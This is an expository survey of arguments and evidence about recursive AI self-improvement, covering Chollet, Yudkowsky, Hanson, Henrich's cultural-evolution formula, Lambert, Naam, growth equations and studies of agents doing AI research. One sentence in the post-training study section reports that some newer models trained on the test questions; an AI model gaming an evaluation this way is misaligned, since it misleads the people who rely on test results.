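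In 2017 neither of them had any data on this. Salvaggio (2026) describes some in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously did in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. If that is roughly right, a shortage of brainpower was slowing progress, and AI has eased it. Salvaggio objects that a computer can check the answers to such tests automatically, and that developers train models heavily on tasks of this type. The objection limits what the estimate covers, but those tasks include writing code, which is a large part of building AI.

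Finally, Chollet argues that self-improvement is common and has never led to an explosion. Science gives scientists better instruments, yet physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous fifty years. When one part of a system improves, the others hold it back. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially, which refutes the broadest form of the claim, that nothing recursive grows exponentially in practice. But economic growth is weak evidence about science, where he broadly accepts Chollet's description of recent history, though he again blames human institutions.

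### Culture as the source of human ability

Anthropologists have tested the claim that human ability belongs mostly to groups. Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their dominance to cumulative culture, in which each generation learns the techniques of the last and adds to them, eventually producing techniques that no one person could invent. Esther Herrmann and colleagues, in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but far better on problems that involved learning from others or understanding them.

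This supports the objection that people owe part of their lead over chimpanzees to a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge. That gain can't explain the whole lead, because two-year-olds still have most of their mental development ahead of them, and chimpanzees raised in human homes don't develop human-level intelligence.

Tasmania is the most famous case of a culture that lost techniques. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and the few thousand people there had no outside contact until Europeans arrived. By then they used only about two dozen kinds of tools, while people on the mainland had hundreds. The islanders had missed later inventions, but they had also stopped using techniques they once had. Archaeologists find bone tools at older Tasmanian sites but none from roughly the last 3,500 years, and fish bones disappear from the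 sites around the same time.

Henrich proposed an explanation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Suppose that everyone in a population of *N* tries to copy its most skilled member. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but attempts vary, with a spread of β, and occasionally someone does better than the master. The average change in skill per generation is then

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

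In a large population, somebody will probably equal or beat the master, and the next generation can copy that person. In a small one this happens too rarely, and the skill decays. Maintaining the skill takes about 1,700 people if α is eight times β, and about 4,500 if it is nine times β. An isolated population could therefore keep its simple techniques and lose its difficult ones without anyone becoming less intelligent.

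Other evidence is mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing tools of ten island societies. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. But Mark Collard and colleagues found in 2005 that among 20 hunter-gatherer groups, toolkits varied with the risk of food shortage, not with population. Critics of the Tasmanian story add that giving up fish may have been a sensible choice on an island with plenty of seals. In a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, groups of up to 16 people designed arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and larger groups were better at preserving the more difficult design. The mechanism is therefore real, but nobody knows how much of history it explains.

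Unlike a child raised in the jungle, a language model learns from much of what people have written down. This is a good answer to the claim that an artificial mind would have to start from scratch. However, a line of models can gain this advantage only once. Later models train on the same writing, plus whatever people and machines have added since, and they still lack the skills that nobody wrote down.

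Henrich designed his formula for human crafts, but it also gives a rough idea of what copying would change. Exact copies lose nothing, so α falls to zero and a population of any size can keep what it knows. This removes the Tasmanian problem, and with it one of the main ways in which surroundings limit people, who, as Griffiths stressed, cannot copy knowledge directly from brain to brain. Progress then depends on β, the variety of the attempts, and on the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 raises the rate of improvement by only about 60%. Identical copies might also make such similar attempts that β is tiny, in which case they would retain knowledge very well but possibly produce little that is new.

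### What Chollet has said since

Chollet's later work puts much more weight on what happens inside the machine. The 2025 edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, defines intelligence as an efficiency ratio, the range of new situations a system can handle for a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. His ARC-AGI puzzles test this by giving a few examples of an unfamiliar pattern and asking for the next one. Language models grew by a factor of about 50,000 between 2019 and 2025, but without extra reasoning during the test, their scores on the original puzzles rose only from 0% to around 10%. Then OpenAI's o3 model, which searched through possible lines of reasoning during the test, scored 76% at about $200 a puzzle. Chollet saw this result as showing the first signs of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model. The gain came from a better way of thinking, since the puzzles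 had not changed and o3 had no body or upbringing.

By March 2026 Chollet's complaint had almost reversed. In his 2017 essay, he warned that a superb brain would lack the surroundings it needed. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he says that models hold more knowledge than a person does but are very bad at recombining it when they meet something new. The machines had absorbed a great deal of human culture but lacked the brain to use it well. He still keeps some of the older view. His newest puzzles are small video games without instructions, which a player must explore to learn what the controls do. They take five or ten minutes to learn, while a person learns continually for decades, so he would not call a perfect score human-level intelligence.

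The textbook also contains a proposal that fits the views of Chollet's 2017 critics. Chollet expects future systems to solve new problems by assembling reusable pieces of program, and to store each new piece in a library open to every copy. Any problem would need solving only once, which would make the systems "constantly self-improving". The process would resemble cumulative human culture, but with perfect copying. Chollet has also co-founded a laboratory to build such systems, and Y Combinator's *Ndea*, a company profile, describes its aim as a "factory for rapid scientific advancement". This ambition is hard to reconcile with his earlier prediction that better brains would make no qualitative difference to progress.

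Chollet still disagrees mostly about how much better than people a mind can get. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and criticizes a post in which Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. According to Towell, Chollet also says that people can already get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory from external tools. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time. Towell's example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins from thousands of interactions that no one could consider together. This is a good example of a limit that notebooks don't remove, but people built AlphaFold and now use its predictions, so Chollet could count it as one more external tool.

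### Hanson's economy of small improvements

The economist Robin Hanson also thinks that ability is spread across a society, but he draws a different conclusion about speed. His debate with Yudkowsky began in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson had estimated that the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. Another such jump, perhaps caused by AI, could shorten the doubling time to weeks.

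Hanson did not believe that one project could do this alone. Most innovations are small, and even the famous ones need many others before they are much use. He expected the power of minds, too, to come from many specialized tools and pieces of knowledge. A project that made everything itself would fall behind others that bought, sold and copied improvements. Even the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain, soon spread to neighboring countries.

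Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could matter more than all the small ones, and that a machine rewriting itself would have little need to trade. He argued that our ancestors did not get ahead of other apes by exchanging brain improvements with them. He later cited AlphaGo Zero, which had a simpler design than its predecessor and surpassed centuries of accumulated human play within days. Hanson's side can answer that its makers relied on chips and decades of research from elsewhere, and that Go requires very little knowledge of the world.

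Language models offer some support for both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One general training method has replaced many hand-built parts, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture, but it works because it absorbs an enormous amount of content from other people, which is closer to Hanson's. Hanson's argument about small improvements bears on whether one system will leave everyone else behind or a whole industry will speed up together. I don't see how it could show that AI progress will be slow, and Hanson never used it that way.

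### What the "self" is

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. At Anthropic the answer has changed. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff wrote the first Claude's code on their laptops, then began to copy short pieces from chatbots, and by 2025 had agents that could write whole files. People outside a company's research staff also contribute. According to Chollet's textbook, over 25,000 people work full time on training data for language models, reviewing failures and supplying better answers.

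If the "self" in self-improvement is one set of weights, a model that helps design its successor is not improving itself. If it is the company, including its staff and models, self-improvement is already happening, but it has also happened in every firm that built its own tools. The second definition is more useful for predicting speed because it includes everything the process has to wait for. Yudkowsky sees no great difference between a hundred agents and one if the hundred act coherently toward a goal when seen from the outside. That seems right for a group made up only of machines, but any steps that still need people will run at human speed.

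A community of agents might be able to take over the role people play. In an interview summarized in Web Directions' *AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that language models still lack the "cultural scaffold" people have, though he imagines groups of them building up their own knowledge. Salvaggio doubts that today's agents are varied enough, since they are usually many instances of one trained model. If they take in only one another's output, they could converge on the same tasks. He accepts that this may be fixable. Developers can already give agents different training, information and instructions.

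Salvaggio also describes a test from the summer of 2026. Researchers took questions from human-written papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, and asked agents to design experiments, run them and evaluate the results. The human researchers then graded the work. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at the rest, and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. This is evidence only about the agents of that summer, but it does show that people were still the ones choosing which ideas were worth testing and noticing when it was time to start again.

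## The view that machines meet limits of their own

Many skeptics of an intelligence explosion accept that machines escape the human limits. A machine does not need thirty years of study, and its knowledge can be copied. They expect AI to speed up research for a while, but they think the gains will fade because machines have weaknesses of their own. For example, a model that is excellent at carrying out research plans may fail to detect a bad one.

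### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that the better scientists understand intelligence, the harder it becomes to make further progress, an effect he called the complexity brake. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert revives the idea in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects. According to the passage he quotes, patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have fallen since.

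Patent counts are weak evidence, because a patent on barbed wire counts as much as one on a microprocessor. Allen's argument is also about understanding, and engineers have made fast progress with language models without understanding intelligence very well. They trained larger networks on more text and found out afterwards what the networks could do. But the complexity brake could still apply to the engineering, and Lambert says that leading models are becoming ever more complex to build. Unlike Jones's burden of knowledge, which comes from having to learn what is already known, this difficulty comes from the subject itself, so copying existing knowledge does not remove it.

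David Thorstad, the philosopher who finds little support for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, argues more broadly against the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and he sees several reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas get harder to find. A process can go no faster than its slowest essential step. Chips cannot shrink forever, and running more of them takes energy and money. Even when hardware has improved exponentially, what it can do has often improved only linearly.

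These are good reasons to doubt that acceleration would last, but weaker reasons to doubt that progress could be fast. Chips improved exponentially for decades despite similar obstacles, and ten doublings are enough for a thousandfold gain. Thorstad can answer that the chip industry kept up this pace only by employing more and more researchers, and a self-improving AI would have to supply that growing effort itself.

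### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

According to Lambert, an intelligence explosion requires models that produce better models, gains that grow with each round, and no loss of efficiency. He accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects friction to undermine all three conditions. He calls the result "lossy self-improvement" and thinks progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

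Some of the friction arises because agents optimize narrow targets. An agent can run experiments all night to lower a model's test loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, but users do not always find the resulting model more useful. Lambert also estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant, lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, where gains are hard to make without damaging the model's other skills. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which is a different skill from improving one number. Lambert remembers similar excitement about AutoML, a set of methods for designing neural networks automatically, but AutoML never changed his own job.

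More agents do not solve this problem, because not all of the work can be shared out. Lambert illustrates the point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction *p* of a job can be divided among *n* workers, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

When 90% of the work can be divided among agents, 100 agents finish it about 9 times as fast as one, and even a billion cannot finish it more than 10 times as fast. In AI research, Lambert expects the part that can't be divided to consist of the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. He doubts that many people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. Companies will also be slow to give agents control of computers worth billions of dollars, so people will keep deciding which projects get to use them.

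Much of this friction comes from people. If a model could choose tasks as well as a good researcher can, nobody would need to think of 300 tasks a day, and a company that trusted its models might also let them allocate the computers. Lambert's case therefore depends heavily on his prediction that models will not soon acquire a top researcher's intuition.

### Naam's estimate

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, this means a *k* of about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the threshold. An initial gain of 10 points would then lead to only another 1 to 2.5 points in all later rounds combined. Naam calls his estimate tentative and says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI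 progress.

As part of his evidence, Naam (2026) reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship holds, using ten times as many tokens would yield roughly 25% more experiments. However, the number of experiments doesn't measure their quality, and a researcher whose agents choose better experiments could learn much more while running hardly any extra.

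Naam also argues that adding agents mainly solves problems faster and does much less to make harder problems solvable. The hardest case for his argument is the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI solved in the fall of 2026. Many people credit a large swarm of agents, and Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that it took 88 hours. In March, Lambert had thought it nearly impossible to direct 10,000 agents at a single problem. But mathematics has an exact standard of success, which AI research often lacks, and one case cannot show how much of the result was due to the swarm and how much to the underlying model.

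Naam's November essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts with company records. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. An extrapolation from benchmark scores implied that by September 1, the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. The figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the gap is smaller but still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

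Critics reply that the results depend on which quantities one plots. Naam's comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, and the size of a point on such an index is arbitrary. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power adds 10 points to a model's score and lets it do tasks ten times as long. For the same models, a chart of points against computing power would show steeply diminishing returns, while a chart of task length would show none.

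Task length is not a neutral measure either. Naam lists the objection that some tasks in the company data may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, no model could succeed 80% of the time. For the dispute about self-improvement, the best measure would be how much useful research a better model adds. The company records come closer to this than benchmark scores do, so Naam is right to take them seriously, but his factor of 5 to 10 depends too much on the choice of measure to settle the dispute. In his September essay, he also found no sign of acceleration, but METR has since reported one at Anthropic. Naam objects that Anthropic had the most compelling evidence removed from the published report.

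AI researchers often point to more tangible limits. In a set of interviews from March 2026, constraints on self-improvement came up in 16 transcripts, with computing power mentioned in 11 of them and data in 5. Good judgment makes such shortages matter less, because a researcher who picks the right experiments needs to run fewer.

### Carrying out a plan and rethinking it

Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, looked for this kind of judgment in 1,338 runs in which agents post-trained small language models. Each agent had ten hours and one high-end chip. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University, defined a strategy as the choice of training method, data source and training stages. They counted everything else, such as fixing bugs or adjusting the learning rate, as execution.

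An agent that never changes its first strategy *s*₁ can fall short in two ways. If *V*\* is the best possible score, *V*\*(*s*₁) the best score that the first strategy allows, and *V* the score the agent reaches, then

*V*\* − *V* = [*V*\* − *V*\*(*s*₁)] + [*V*\*(*s*₁) − *V*]

Better execution reduces only the second bracket. The first stays the same until the agent tries something else.

The agents were good at execution, repairing their own failures and improving on the raw model on every benchmark. But they changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 transitions between training runs (2.1%). Their first choice of strategy also depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by adjusting all of the model's weights, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained only a small part of them, even on the same benchmarks. Keeping the same strategy can be reasonable, since switching takes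 time and the agents had only ten hours. However, they rarely switched even on a set of competition mathematics problems where their scores stayed near zero.

Lim and colleagues then tried to find out what was missing by giving an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of past experiments, a library of training skills and a second agent to evaluate its work. With this help, it closed 75.1% of the gap between the raw model and the version released by the model's developers, up from 48.6%. Yet it followed all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. In one run, the agent wrote a program for reinforcement learning, the method the evaluator kept recommending, but never started it. Extra computation also did little on the hardest benchmark, where about 14 million additional tokens led to one more correct answer.

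Human advice made a bigger difference. When a person changed the plan before training began, the agent carried out the new plan competently but then got stuck in it. When the researchers restarted a finished run from partway through and told the agent to switch to a specific alternative, it beat its original result on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. The agent could carry out a better strategy once someone had named it. When the researchers only asked it to reconsider, it always decided to continue as before.

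The experiment with human advice was small. It used one raw model and one randomly selected run per benchmark, and the researchers chose the alternative strategy and when to switch to it. It also used an older agent. Lim and colleagues had tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but these gave erratic results or trained on the test questions. It is therefore unclear whether newer models are better at changing strategy, though training on the test questions is not evidence of good research judgment.

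### Questions without a score

Post-training gives an agent a score to improve, but the summer test of agents on unpublished research questions did not. Salvaggio used that test as evidence that people still choose the ideas. The test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), took its questions from two papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when the data given to a model have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

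The human authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 on a conference reviewer's scale, both clear rejections. The agents succeeded with the engineering, which included hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

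The agents then discarded those hypotheses after small, weak tests. They began with their most ambitious ideas, so they ended up settling on the least interesting ones. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but committed itself after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused, even though the papers were still below the standard for acceptance in their own reviews.

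Those reviews identified many of the same faults as the human experts, but mixed them with minor complaints. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents kept adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when a researcher might have started again. The resulting papers were honest but reported little. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results to make them look better.

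Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and had themselves answered the same questions in their own way, which may have biased them. The main finding probably does not depend on that bias, because the papers also broke basic rules such as the page limit. When one experiment was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software, nearly all of the same failures occurred, so the problem was not limited to one company's model, at least in the summer of 2026.

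### Whether the gap is closing

The best evidence of improvement comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that tests research judgment separately from programming. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes and runs all the code. Human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, worked under the same conditions, with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one chip. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt at each became the standard.

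Jaffe and Sherburn measure judgment by how much computing time it saves. If an expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it took 14 months to double.

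The final scores alone do not show this acceleration. Relative to the experts' results, they have doubled steadily every 14.6 months since 2023. The speed at which models reach a good answer is therefore improving faster than the quality of their answers. The rapid trend also covers less than a year and only eight tasks, so it may not last. If it does last, and also holds for work at the leading companies, runaway progress becomes more likely. When Jaffe and Sherburn entered the trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that better research judgment alone would produce such progress rose from 51% to 88%.

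Each TasteVal task gives the model a problem, a clear score and quick feedback, so it doesn't test how well models choose problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests this by giving models the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025, asking them for proposals, and comparing these with the papers that researchers in the area published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas, the six models fell well short of the human researchers' taste. This is some evidence that models were still much worse than researchers at choosing what to study in November 2026, after they had caught up with experts at choosing experiments. But the comparison is an imperfect measure of that skill, because researchers follow fashions and a good idea that none of them had would score badly.

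The two studies in which agents failed to rethink their plans used older models than Opus 5.5, so their results may understate what the best systems can do. On problems with a quick and reliable score, the weakness in judgment seems to be shrinking fast. There is no comparable trend for open-ended questions, and it would be a mistake to infer one from TasteVal.

Patel expects AI to learn to do the open-ended part too. In passages that Smith quotes, he argues that wherever AI could practice a task thousands of times and check its answers, it went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years, and that AI research also allows this kind of practice and checking. His argument is plausible for much of the work, such as making training faster. It is less plausible for deciding whether a line of research is worth a year's effort, because each attempt takes a long time and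 people may disagree about the result.

To give agents more practice, Lim and colleagues suggest stopping many runs at the same point, letting one copy continue and another change course, and training agents on which copy did better. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could provide a training signal if they can tell good research from bad. Their experiment could not show whether they can, because both papers reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right each time.

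## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

When an AI system becomes a better researcher, it can work on the next improvement faster. But the next improvement is also likely to be harder, because the easy ideas have already been used. Good assumed that the gain in ability would outweigh the extra difficulty, and Chalmers made this a premise of his argument. Economists have since put both effects into one equation, which shows what an intelligence explosion would require and what someone would have to measure to predict one.

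### The growth equation

The equation comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, a different economist from the Benjamin Jones who measured the burden of knowledge. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a Forethought paper from August 2026, applies it to AI:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of technology. For AI it stands for algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation it takes to reach a given level of capability. If A doubles, the same result takes half the computation.
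- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is.
- λ (at most 1) measures how much extra researchers help. They duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, so if λ is 0.5, doubling their number speeds up progress by only 41%.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size can raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, the percentage shrinks as A rises.

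With a fixed number of human researchers and a β above 0, percentage growth has to slow. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because it also allowed the population to grow. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years, growth had sped up roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. So humanity had its own feedback loop, in which better technology supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop was slow because people take about two decades to grow up, and it weakened when richer families began to have fewer children.

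Artificial researchers don't have to grow up. Their number depends directly on the technology they are improving:

L = C × A

where C is the computing power devoted to research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, which we can call k. Writing r for 1 + λ − β leaves

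dA/dt = k A^r

Growth accelerates if r is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. This means the help from additional artificial researchers has to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, r is 0.8. If the values are swapped, r is 1.2.

Suppose k is 1 per year and A starts at 1. Then A is e^t if r = 1, and (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r)) otherwise. The table shows A for three values of r.

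| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The three cases differ little after one year, but after four years the largest figure is 165 times the smallest. Even with r = 0.8, where the growing difficulty has the larger effect, efficiency rises 32-fold in five years, while its growth rate falls from 100% a year to 50%. Progress can therefore be very fast for several years despite diminishing returns.

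The value of r determines the shape of the curve, and k determines its timescale. If k were a tenth as large, the case with r = 1.2 would reach infinity in year 50 instead of year 5. Someone could therefore accept that r is above 1 and still expect a few decades of fairly slow progress.

Efficiency can't become infinite. When an equation produces an infinity, physicists often conclude that something missing from it becomes important before that point, and the same reading makes sense here. The model also leaves out the chips that artificial researchers need for their experiments.

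### How long each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one, so progress comes in rounds. Generation time is the length of one round, from one improved system to the next.

If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, however short, capability cannot become infinite in finite time. Only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite. This is true even if every round multiplies capability by more than the one before.

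Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in 1985 that makes the point easier to see. Suppose that computer speeds double every two years, and that AI systems take over the work of making faster computers. After the first doubling, these systems think twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total time is

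2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

so speeds double infinitely many times within four years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce the new chips. The first four doublings take 3.75 years, as before, and make computers 16 times as fast. Every later doubling also takes three months. At the end of year four, when speed becomes infinite in Solomonoff's original version, computers are only 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 every year, reaching 512 times the original speed by the end of year five and about 540 million times by the end of year ten.

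Even without a floor, rounds can shrink too slowly for growth to become infinite. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n*² of a year instead, all the rounds together take less than 20 months. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this difference in his own version of Solomonoff's model. Infinite growth depends much more on shorter rounds than on larger gains, because when rounds shrink fast enough, growth becomes infinite even if each round adds the same amount.

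*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers it very likely that rounds of improvement have a minimum length. AI research contains many feedback loops, and one round can take seconds (redesigning a scaffold), months (improving a model's training) or decades (replacing the machines that print today's chips). The fastest loops change only a small part of the system and would soon run out of useful changes if the rest stayed the same. The paper sketches a path on which AI capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research, then accelerates as AI takes over the work and rounds get shorter. Once rounds cannot get any shorter, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, until capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

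Diminishing returns are a strong argument against infinite growth, which hardly anyone expects, but a much weaker one against dangerously fast progress. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing how quickly returns diminish, each year would bring a decade of progress. Generation time is also the biggest difference between people and machines. Even if each round of improvement took three months, a machine could go through 100 rounds in the roughly 25 years of a human generation.

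Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a related limit on finite growth. Burtsev, a mathematician in London, defines a reproduction number

R = χa / σ

where *a* is how much a gain in capability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of this benefit that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1, as with *k* in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. In Jones's equation, if nothing is lost along the way, R is simply λ/β. Much of the friction that Lambert describes would lower χ.

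In this model, more researchers and chips can make progress faster without changing R. They can also speed up the amplification, but if a development cycle takes τ years, small gains can grow at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ a year. With an R of 2 and a six-month cycle, small gains can at most double every six months, however much the company spends. For gains to grow faster than that, the company has to shorten the cycle or raise R.

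### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

Determining which side of the line AI is on requires values for these quantities. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt at estimating them in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which examines when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs.

Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. Three of them form the loop, and acceleration sustains itself if

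(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows by 1%, or λ/β in Jones's terms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year, so they set the return at 1. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, steady growth has required more and more research.

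For the effect of efficiency on capability, they use 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the index of benchmark scores that Naam used. At this value, a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to a model's score. The size of an ECI point is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the result here. If points were half as large, the same gain in efficiency would add twice as many, and each would contribute half as much to research.

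Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence for the middle elasticity, the effect of an additional ECI point on research productivity, so they calculate how large it would have to be to reach the threshold. Each point would have to raise productivity by about 15%, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

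To see how close companies are, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 along with the coding agent Claude Code. The two models are 16 points apart. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is

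4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

Even 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely exaggerated, and research needs more than people's work. Two other estimates are lower. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. METR (2026) calculated that if coding took up half of researchers' time and the code was as good as before, this would make them about 2.8 times as productive, or 7% per point over the same 16 points. In a METR survey, technical workers put their gains from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point. But METR (2026) warns against taking such answers at face value, because people in an earlier study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of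 40 percentage points.

All of these figures are below the 15% threshold, but the threshold is very uncertain. It depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing, and published estimates range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year when they include every stage of development. If efficiency grows 10 times a year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. If it grows 1.5 times a year, the threshold is over 40%. Research effort is just as hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but nobody outside the companies knows what share of research spending this represents.

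An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent return would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has probably been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger. That seems a fair reading of the data, though the calculation is more useful as a guide to what companies should measure.

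Feedback below the threshold still speeds things up. In terms of the chain reaction, 9% against a threshold of 15% is a *k* of about 0.6. An initial gain then leads to further gains that add up to

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 2.5

times the original. A company in this position could progress more than twice as fast as it would without the feedback, but its pace would level off there unless *k* kept rising. The survey answers imply a *k* of 0.1 to 0.3, which is close to Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2.

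This calculation also leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data that improve models further. This economic loop makes acceleration easier to sustain, although Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

The models described so far treat capability as one quantity, but an AI system needs only certain abilities to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with that work, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research, so AI could keep getting better at making training cheaper without improving nearly as much at running a company or treating patients.

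The same skills would probably help with other work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and much of programming. A narrow acceleration might therefore solve famous mathematical problems while progress stayed slow in fields where results are harder to check. Similarly, the agents improved rapidly on TasteVal, where each task has a clear score, but had weaker results on open-ended questions.

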